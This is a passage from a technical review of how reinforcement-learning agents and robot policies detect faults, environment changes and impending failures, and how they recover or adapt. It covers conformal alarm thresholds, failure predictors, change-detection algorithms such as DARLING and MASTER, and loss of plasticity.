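X is the list of rewards so far, Σ is their covariance matrix, and 1ᵀ is a row of ones. The formula gives noisy steps less weight and uses correlated steps to cancel shared fluctuations. An unusually low s triggers the alarm. If the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution and the fault lowers every step equally, no test with the same false-alarm rate detects more faults. If all steps had the same variance and every pair had the same correlation, the weights would be equal and the test would do no better than one based on the average reward.

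To set the threshold, a program draws whole episodes at random from the normal record and joins them into simulated runs of 30 or 50 episodes. It then picks the threshold at which 5% of these runs would raise an alarm. Drawing whole episodes preserves the relations between their steps. In the experiments, the measured false-alarm rates were close to 5%.

Greenberg and Mannor's tests sometimes did far better than the standard methods. In Pendulum, where the agent keeps a pole upright, they tripled the penalty for using force. Their tests detected the change every time, usually within a few episodes, while a test on the average reward never detected it. The variance of the reward in this task can differ between steps by a factor of 100,000, so the average is mostly noise. In some HalfCheetah tests, the standard methods did better with the first 100 steps than with ten full episodes of 1,000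 steps each, because the later steps were noisier.

The weights can also make the test unreliable. When the pole was longer, some rewards fell but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, so the basic test missed the change. When the pole was shorter, the test raised an alarm even though the average reward had gone up. Greenberg and Mannor consider this a useful early warning, but an operator who cares only about total reward would call it a false alarm. Their most dependable version ran three tests together, including the simple average, and worked for every change they tried.

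Both approaches need to measure a reward or cost while the policy is in use. A robot can often measure whether it lifted a mug, but a heating controller trained on a reward for comfort may have no way to measure comfort in a real house.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal prediction can limit false alarms without using rewards. Suppose an engineer records 99 normal runs of a robot and notes the highest detector score in each. If the next run is also normal, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. If the alarm sounds whenever a score exceeds the 95th-lowest recorded score, the chance of a false alarm in that run is 5%. This holds for any detector, even one that produces random numbers, so the guarantee doesn't show that the detector will notice a fault.

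*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* reports a stronger guarantee, a detection rate of 1 − δ for real shifts. Its detector uses five networks trained to compress and reconstruct the next state, given the current one. A transition unlike those in training should give a large reconstruction error. The alarm goes off only if all five errors exceed a threshold taken from normal transitions.

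That guarantee doesn't follow from normal data alone, because a fault could produce errors no larger than normal ones. A lander stuck on the ground, for example, might be very easy to reconstruct. The procedure as printed also sets the threshold at the δ quantile of the normal errors, so with δ at 0.05, about 95% of normal errors would exceed it. The paper acknowledges that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and uses five networks partly to reduce false alarms.

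The detector still separates normal from altered conditions fairly well. Its average AUROC for changes such as different gravity or disturbed actions was between 0.73 and 0.81 on four simulated tasks, higher than any rival's. But DEXTER, the detector that examines ten readings together, did better on disturbed actions in three of the four tasks. These comparisons don't depend on the guarantee.

The ranking argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new scores is equally likely. Successive steps of one run usually violate this, since a robot that is off balance now will probably be off balance a moment later. Using one score per run, as in the example, avoids that problem, but the runs must still be exchangeable with each other. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists other things that can break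 exchangeability, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate the robot. Any of these can raise the false-alarm rate above the guaranteed level without harming the robot's work.

Small samples also weaken the guarantee. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) and *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) both use thresholds that vary over the course of a run, but the second treats its error rate as approximate because it omits a correction for sample size. With 20 recorded runs, for example, an uncorrected 5% threshold would be the 19th-lowest score, which a new normal run has a 2/21 chance, or 9.5%, of exceeding.

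### Would the alarm have come in time?

In 2024, Haider and colleagues tested whether detecting a change would have prevented accidents. A simulated robot arm had learned to move a box to a target and succeeded in 99 of 100 normal episodes. They then changed the box in five ways and counted the episodes in which it fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm. The fallback policy was to stop moving. For each fall, they replayed the episode, stopping the arm earlier each time until the box no longer fell.

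The three detectors in the comparison looked good by the usual measure, with average AUROCs of about 0.90. The table gives more practical results for the dynamics model, which caught the most falls in time.

| Change | Falls in 100 episodes | Falls that stopping could prevent | Falls with an alarm in time | Other episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
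| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere in place of the box | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Box moving by itself | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

The fourth column appears to count all falls, including those that stopping could not prevent. If so, even a perfect detector would have scored only 40% with the moving box. The dynamics model would have caught about 122 of the 151 preventable falls, or about 81%, which is much better than its 65% average.

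The last column shows the larger problem. Averaged over the five changes, the detectors raised alarms in 81–85% of the episodes without a fall. The box had changed in all of these episodes, so the detectors were right about that. In some, the arm also failed its task, and an alarm might have been useful. But an arm that stops in most of the episodes that would have ended safely isn't much use.

The necessary lead time also varied. On average, the arm had to stop about 10 steps before the fall when the box was near the edge and about 20 steps before when the box was moving. The other two detectors often recognised the sphere only after it had fallen. A detector that compares single states was the best for boxes near the edge, with a timely alarm for 92% of falls. For heavy boxes, which look normal until the arm tries to lift them, the figure was only 10%.

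Haider and colleagues calculated these rates from recorded episodes and did not run the arm with an alarm connected to the fallback. Their results show how many falls such a system could have prevented, but not how much useful work it would have completed.

### Predicting failure in robot policies

More recent detectors are designed to predict failure itself. Most of this work concerns policies that learn from human demonstrations rather than reward, so it is indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

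In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) combine two signals. The first measures how unfamiliar the camera image is. A network is trained on successful runs to copy the output of another network with fixed random weights, so poor copying indicates an unfamiliar image. The second signal is the entropy of the actions the policy might take next. They prefer entropy to variance because variance can be high when a robot could pass an obstacle on either side, even if the robot isn't confused. Measured disagreement among streaming policies had a similar problem.

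They tested the method on three simulated and two real tasks. The last column of the table gives the average time of a correct alarm as a share of the maximum episode length.

| Condition for an alarm | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either signal, constant threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

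The first row has the best overall result, but Römer and colleagues prove their limit on false alarms only for more cautious thresholds, such as the band in the second row. That band's false alarm rate of 16% is still above the 1–10% they aimed for. One likely reason is that the guarantee covers successes under normal conditions, while the tests included successes with unfamiliar objects. They also had only ten recorded runs for each real task, and with so few, a new normal run exceeds the highest recorded score one time in 11.

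The policies' actions became more uncertain in most of the failures, whereas the CoinRun agents' action probabilities barely reacted to the coin.

An alarm 30% of the way through an episode can come too late if the robot dropped the object at 20%. Early alarms also don't prove that a detector can recognize failures. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector can get an excellent average detection time by flagging every run immediately.

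*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) measures the lead directly, as the gap between the alarm and the moment things went wrong, divided by the length of the run. GPT-5.2, a language model, marked that moment in each failed run. The paper's own detector was slightly early in all four settings, while an older detector, SAFE-MLP, was late in three, by as much as 27% of the run. In example runs from *ReAP* (2026), a predictor that uses the robot's planned action usually raised an alarm before a detector that looks for visible signs of failure. When a gripper rotated too far while grasping, only the predictor reacted.

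### When acting on an alarm helps

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an alarm can prevent failure. Landeg and Tambe added a small network to three existing robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The network uses the model's internal features to estimate the probability that the attempt will fail. When that probability exceeds a threshold, the arm retraces its recent movements and the unchanged model tries again.

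On a set of long simulated tasks, success rose from 61.0% to 68.4% for the weakest model, from 85.3% to 92.4% for the second and from 94.7% to 96.3% for the strongest. All the models had the same number of steps with and without the alarm, so extra steps can't explain the gains. But Landeg and Tambe chose the settings partly using these same tests. On runs they hadn't used for this, the strongest model gained only 0.7 points, while the other two gained about as much as before.

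Retreating can also spoil an attempt that was going well. If F and S are the shares of attempts that fail and succeed without the alarm, and the alarm rescues a fraction c of failures and ruins a fraction b of successes, the success rate changes by

cF − bS

For the weakest model on the long tasks, rescuing 30% of failures and ruining 5% of successes would add 0.3 × 39 − 0.05 × 61 ≈ 8.7 points. On one set of easier tasks, the strongest model had 124 successes for every failure, so ruining 1% of those successes would outweigh rescuing every failure.

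*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic result for a more disruptive response, which is to stop the attempt, reset the scene and start again. Suppose 10% of attempts fail, and stopping a failure early saves a fifth of what an unnecessary reset and retry wastes. In 100 attempts, a detector that catches all ten failures saves as much as two unnecessary resets waste, so two false alarms among the 90 successes, or about 2%, would cancel its benefit. With savings and losses measured in simulated tasks, the break-even false-alarm rate for a detector that recognised every failure immediately was 2.0–3.3%. None of the real detectors did better than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons, although conventional measures of accuracy and timing had favoured them in 61 of 75.

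The researchers also restarted failed attempts from saved moments to see when the robot could still have succeeded. For one model, 14 of 66 failures contained a moment from which simply continuing had a reasonable chance of success, because small random variations sometimes led to a better outcome. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, let go if necessary and backed away, raised the number to 34. Under other conditions, the same script made success less likely. When weighing false alarms against failures, the researchers counted time and resets but not damage, so more false alarms would be acceptable for a robot whose failures break things than these figures suggest.

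## Environments that change during use

A robot can recover from a chance failure by backing up and trying again, but this doesn't help much after a lasting change, such as a motor that has lost half its strength. The policy then has to change while it is in use, and often nobody knows when the environment changed or by how much.

An abrupt change happens at one moment, and the rules then stay fixed until the next change. Installing new windows is an abrupt change for a heating controller. A gradual change, or drift, continues over many steps, as when a heat pump wears out.

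### Measuring the cost of change

When the environment changes, the best policy can change too, which makes ordinary regret misleading. Suppose option A pays 1 for the first 500 steps and 0 for the next 500, and option B does the reverse. An agent that always picks A earns 500, as much as any fixed choice could, so its regret against the best fixed choice is 0. Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best choice at each step, and in this case it is 500. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, define it as the expected value of

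Σ (f*ₜ − fₜ(πₜ))

where fₜ(πₜ) is the expected reward of the agent's policy at step t, and f*ₜ is the highest expected reward available at that step.

A variation budget limits how much the environment may change in total. The total is the sum, over all steps, of the largest change in any policy's expected reward. A single jump of 0.4 uses as much of the budget as a drift of 0.001 per step for 400 steps. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses separate budgets for changes in rewards and in transition probabilities.

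If abrupt changes divide T steps into L stable stretches, the best possible guarantee on dynamic regret grows as √(LT), ignoring constants and logarithms. If a variation budget Δ limits the total change instead, the guarantee grows as Δ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T. Both grow more slowly than T when L and Δ stay fixed, so the average regret per step shrinks over time. But if the environment drifts by the same amount at every step, Δ grows in proportion to T, and no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret will shrink.

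### The limit on detection delay

An agent that relearns only after an alarm also loses reward while it waits for the alarm. Statisticians have a standard limit on how short this delay can be, which Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, review:

delay ≥ ln γ / D, approximately

Here γ is the average number of observations between false alarms, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula intuitively. Each observation after the change adds D units of evidence on average, and the detector needs ln γ units to raise an alarm. CUSUM, the running total from the lander tests, reaches this limit as false alarms become very rare, provided its designer knows both distributions.

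If a reading has a standard deviation of 1 and its average rises by 1, D is 0.5. With one false alarm per 1,000 readings, the limit on the delay is 6.9/0.5, or about 14 readings. With one per million, it is about 28, so making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay. The size of the change matters much more. If the average rises by 0.5, D falls to 0.125 and the delay is four times as long.

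The formula is unreliable when false alarms are frequent compared with the delay. For a rise of 0.1 and one false alarm per 1,000 readings, it gives a delay of about 1,380 readings, but an alarm that went off at random once every 1,000 readings on average would be quicker. Xie and colleagues show one simulated run with a rise of 0.1 at reading 500, which CUSUM detected 60 readings later. A lower threshold would have detected the rise sooner but caused a false alarm at reading 112.

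*FAST* (2026) shows that when an observer can choose what to measure, the most informative measurement sets the limit. If the observer measures only things that have not changed, D is zero and the observer cannot detect the change, however long it waits.

### Changes that a policy never tests

A well-trained agent can easily miss a change in its environment. Suppose option A gives an average reward of 0.6 and option B gives 0.4, so the agent always picks A. Then B's average rises to 0.8. The rewards from A stay the same, so the agent does not detect the change. For as long as it runs, it averages 0.2 less per step than it would by picking B.

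An agent that tries B on 5% of steps collects 20 samples of B in about 400 steps. If 20 samples are enough to detect the change, the agent picks A on the other 380 steps and loses 380 × 0.2 = 76 in reward. Trying B also reduces the average reward by 0.01 per step before the change. More frequent tests would shorten the delay but increase this loss. In this example, 5% is the best rate if B improves after 8,000 steps, because the agent then loses 80 to tests before the change and 76 to the delay after it.

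A change can also be hidden in data the agent does collect. In the mirrored-camera example from Wibowo and colleagues, the agent's observations look the same as before until it moves and the image shifts the wrong way. Even then, the cause may be unclear, because reversed controls could produce the same effect. Wibowo and colleagues leave identifying the changed component from such data to future work.

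### DARLING: probe, test and restart

*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) adds tests for change to an ordinary learning algorithm, the base learner. In most episodes, the base learner acts and learns as usual. At regular intervals, DARLING inserts a probing episode in which it chooses every action at random. It uses the data from these episodes only to detect changes, not to train the base learner.

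DARLING keeps a record of the rewards for each combination of state, action and step within the episode. For each combination, it also keeps a record for every possible next state, entering a 1 if that state came next and a 0 if it didn't. A change in the rewards or the transition dynamics will change the average of at least one record.

Whenever a record gets a new result, DARLING checks every way of splitting the record into an earlier and a later part. The test computes

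k · d(m₁, m) + (n − k) · d(m₂, m)

where n is the number of results, k is the number in the earlier part, and m₁, m₂ and m are the averages of the earlier part, the later part and the whole record. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes with those averages. The alarm goes off if the total for any split reaches ln(n^1.5/δ), where δ limits the chance of a false alarm.

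Suppose 20 results average 0.4 and the next 20 average 0.8. The total is about 3.5, but the threshold is about 10.9 with the value of δ used in the experiments, so the test raises no alarm. It would need about 75 results on each side of the change. The 20 samples in the example with options A and B would therefore be too few for a test this strict.

After an alarm, DARLING finishes the episode, resets the base learner to its untrained state and clears all the records.

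Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that DARLING's dynamic regret grows as √(SAH³NT), ignoring logarithmic factors, for a task with S states, A actions, H steps per episode, T episodes and N changes. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a lower rate in the worst case. The proof for DARLING assumes that random actions reach every state with some minimum probability, and that changes are far enough apart for the test to collect its data. Collecting the data can take a long time. If random actions reach a state in 10% of probing episodes and there are four actions, each record for that state gains one result per 40 probing episodes, so 75 results take about 3,000 probing episodes.

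The experiments covered ten simulated benchmarks of 50,000 episodes each, with up to 659 changes on average. DARLING earned more total reward than the methods it was compared with at every rate of abrupt change, and it also did well under gradual drift. Almost all the experiments violated the proof's assumptions, so the theorem does not guarantee these results.

It is also unclear how much of DARLING's success came from detection. DARLING used a newer base learner than some of its rivals, and its probing episodes are very rare. Their share is √(kSAH) / (2√T · (ln T)²), where k starts at 1 and rises by 1 at each restart. With 20 states (S), 4 actions (A), 10 steps per episode (H) and 50,000 episodes (T), that is 27 probing episodes in the whole run if there are no restarts. If every episode began in the same state, the probing episodes would try each action there about seven times, which is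 too few for the test to raise an alarm even if the results switch from all 0s to all 1s. In tasks of about this size, most of DARLING's advantage may therefore come from the base learner.

### Adapting without an alarm

Other methods need no alarm because they continually forget old data. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014), an early paper on variation budgets, divides time into batches and restarts the learner at the start of each. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, compare periodic restarts with sliding windows, which use only the most recent observations, and discounting, which gradually reduces the weight of older ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, an observation from 100 steps ago counts about 37% as much as a new one. Wei and Srivastava prove that all three methods achieve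 the best possible growth rate for worst-case regret.

Forgetting also makes the agent retest its options, because these methods prefer options whose value is uncertain. When the old results for option B drop out of the window, B becomes uncertain and the agent tries it again. These methods can also follow a gradual change that never produces a clear alarm. However, they discard useful data while the environment is stable, and the best window length depends on how fast the environment changes, so a designer who doesn't know that rate has to guess the length.

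In 2021, Wei and Luo introduced MASTER, an algorithm intended to handle a changing environment without an advance estimate of how much it will change. MASTER runs copies of a learner on random schedules and restarts them when their rewards look inconsistent with a stable environment. In 2024, Gerogiannis and colleagues found that its two tests for change can't trigger a restart in a run of any practical length. One test compares the learner's optimistic estimates with its actual rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the average gap can't exceed 1, but in a run of a million steps the test requires an average gap of at least 5.2 to trigger a restart.

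The study gives the minimum length of a run as 1.24 billion steps. That figure matches the stricter of MASTER's two tests. By the same formulas, the other test could raise an alarm after about 80 million steps. Both runs are far too long for most uses, and in shorter ones MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random.

In the paper on DARLING, Gerogiannis and colleagues also reported an error in MASTER's proof. The proof conditions on an event that changes the probabilities of the random schedule, but still uses the original probabilities. They know of no way to repair it. These criticisms all come from one research group, and a flawed proof doesn't show that MASTER performs badly. But the problem with the thresholds does not depend on that error, and the group's simulations also show it.

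Methods that test the environment directly look more practical. In *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined forced exploration, change detection and restarts in nine kinds of bandit problem, where actions affect rewards but not later states. Their method performed better than competing methods, including some that received information about the changes in advance. It doesn't have to try every possible action. For example, a shop that can display 10 of its 100 products at a time, and observes the response to each one, can test them all in ten displays without trying every combination. The method's performance guarantee requires changes to be large enough to detect and far enough apart, but the algorithm doesn't need to know when they will happen.

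### Finding faults before they matter

Some faults don't affect the current task. A robot using only its legs produces no evidence that an arm motor has weakened, but its next task may need the arm. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, allow the agent a few test movements before revealing its next task.

Each test movement exercises one motor. The agent compares the response with predictions for a healthy motor and a weakened one, and updates the probability that each motor is faulty. It then picks the test with the greatest expected reduction in risk relative to the resources it uses. The agent also uses these responses, and a few further tests, to estimate how much strength a weakened motor has left.

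The agent then increases its commands to compensate, multiplying them by E[G]/E[G²], where G is the share of normal strength that remains and E is the expected value. For a motor that is equally likely to have 40% or 60% of its normal strength, this gives 0.5/0.26, or about 1.92. Finally, the agent calculates a cautious lower bound on its return for each possible task and uses a fallback policy if the bound is too low.

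Nguyen and Huynh compared their method with seven others on six simulated robots. Each figure in the "best rival" columns is the highest result among those seven, so different figures may come from different methods.

| Robot | Faults detected | Best rival | Return | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 55.5% | 32.5% | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| HalfCheetah | 75.0% | 33.5% | 0.987 | 0.969 |
| Hopper | 98.5% | 98.5% | 0.994 | 0.892 |
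| Humanoid | 16.5% | 24.0% | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Swimmer | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Walker2d | 73.5% | 77.0% | 0.991 | 0.960 |

Detecting more faults did not always raise the return. On Ant, the new method detected far more faults than any other method but had a slightly lower return than the best of them. On Hopper, it detected no more faults than the best other method but had a much higher return, probably because it estimated the motor's remaining strength more accurately. The new method's advantage was largest for severe faults and disappeared for mild ones, where the motor's response was hard to distinguish from noise.

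The detection rates cover only trials with a fault, so they do not measure false alarms. The method also assumes that at most one motor has failed. Its lower bounds were not very dependable. In tests with unfamiliar levels of damage, 27% of the bounds were violated, and the agent used its fallback 64% of the time.

### Recovery depends on what changed

Wibowo and colleagues tested how well three standard algorithms recover without an alarm or a restart. The agents learned to reach a goal on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles, and saw only the area around them. After 250 episodes, the researchers changed one of the five components in their taxonomy, and the agents kept learning for another 150.

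Over the last 50 episodes before the change, DQN succeeded 96% of the time, A2C 81% and PPO 73%. The table lists the lowest success rate after the change, followed by the rate at the end. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's view moved by one cell in each direction | 17%, then 61% | 33%, then 65% | 54%, then 90% |
| Obstacles began to move | 66%, then 91% | 41%, then 44% | 29%, then 40% |
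| Episodes began on a different side | 29%, then 48% | 58%, then 81% | 33%, then 62% |
| The agent's outputs were rounded | 72%, then 77% | 76%, then 78% | 75%, then 83% |
| Rewards and penalties had new sizes | 46%, then 68% | 53%, then 61% | 50%, then 62% |

DQN recovered better than PPO when the obstacles began to move (91% against 40%) but worse when the view shifted (61% against 90%). A test with only one of these changes would therefore have favoured one algorithm. The exact ranking is uncertain because results varied widely between runs and several differences were small by comparison. PPO was also still improving when the environment changed, so its final rates include some ordinary learning.

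Wibowo and colleagues also report the immediate effect of each change, which was never more than 2 percentage points. But each success rate is an average over the previous 50 episodes, so one failed episode can lower it by at most 2 points, and the small effects don't show that the changes were harmless at first. When episodes began on a different side, DQN's rate fell by exactly 2 points, which means it failed the first episode in all five runs. The study didn't measure confidence, so it doesn't show whether the agents were over-confident while they were failing.

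### When a network can no longer relearn

Even an agent that detects a change immediately may be unable to adapt, because neural networks can gradually lose the ability to learn. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier but can still learn new things.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, demonstrated the effect with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They trained one network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. Every task used a new pair, though the same kind of object could return in a different pair. Each task had 1,200 pictures for training and 200 for testing. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.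 Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear network.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the work, added a simulated four-legged robot trained with PPO. The friction between its feet and the floor changed every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got worse with each new level of friction. Even when the friction stayed constant, PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. This can happen in a stable environment because the agent's training data changes as its behaviour changes.

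Most of the units in the robot's network had become dormant, or almost never active. A full restart, as in DARLING, would fix this but also erase everything the agent had learned. Dohare and colleagues instead reset a tiny share of the least-used units at each step, a method they call continual backpropagation. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, this method largely preserved the robot's ability to adapt. The penalty alone also helped, but in the test with constant friction it made the weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour.

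Researchers have not settled on a single cause of plasticity loss. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep networks with only linear units do not lose plasticity. Such networks can represent only linear relationships, so the paper tries to balance linear and non-linear processing. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites work that attributes the loss to dormant units or to the curvature of the function that training minimises. It also cites attempts to reduce "churn", in which training on some inputs unintentionally changes the network's outputs for others.
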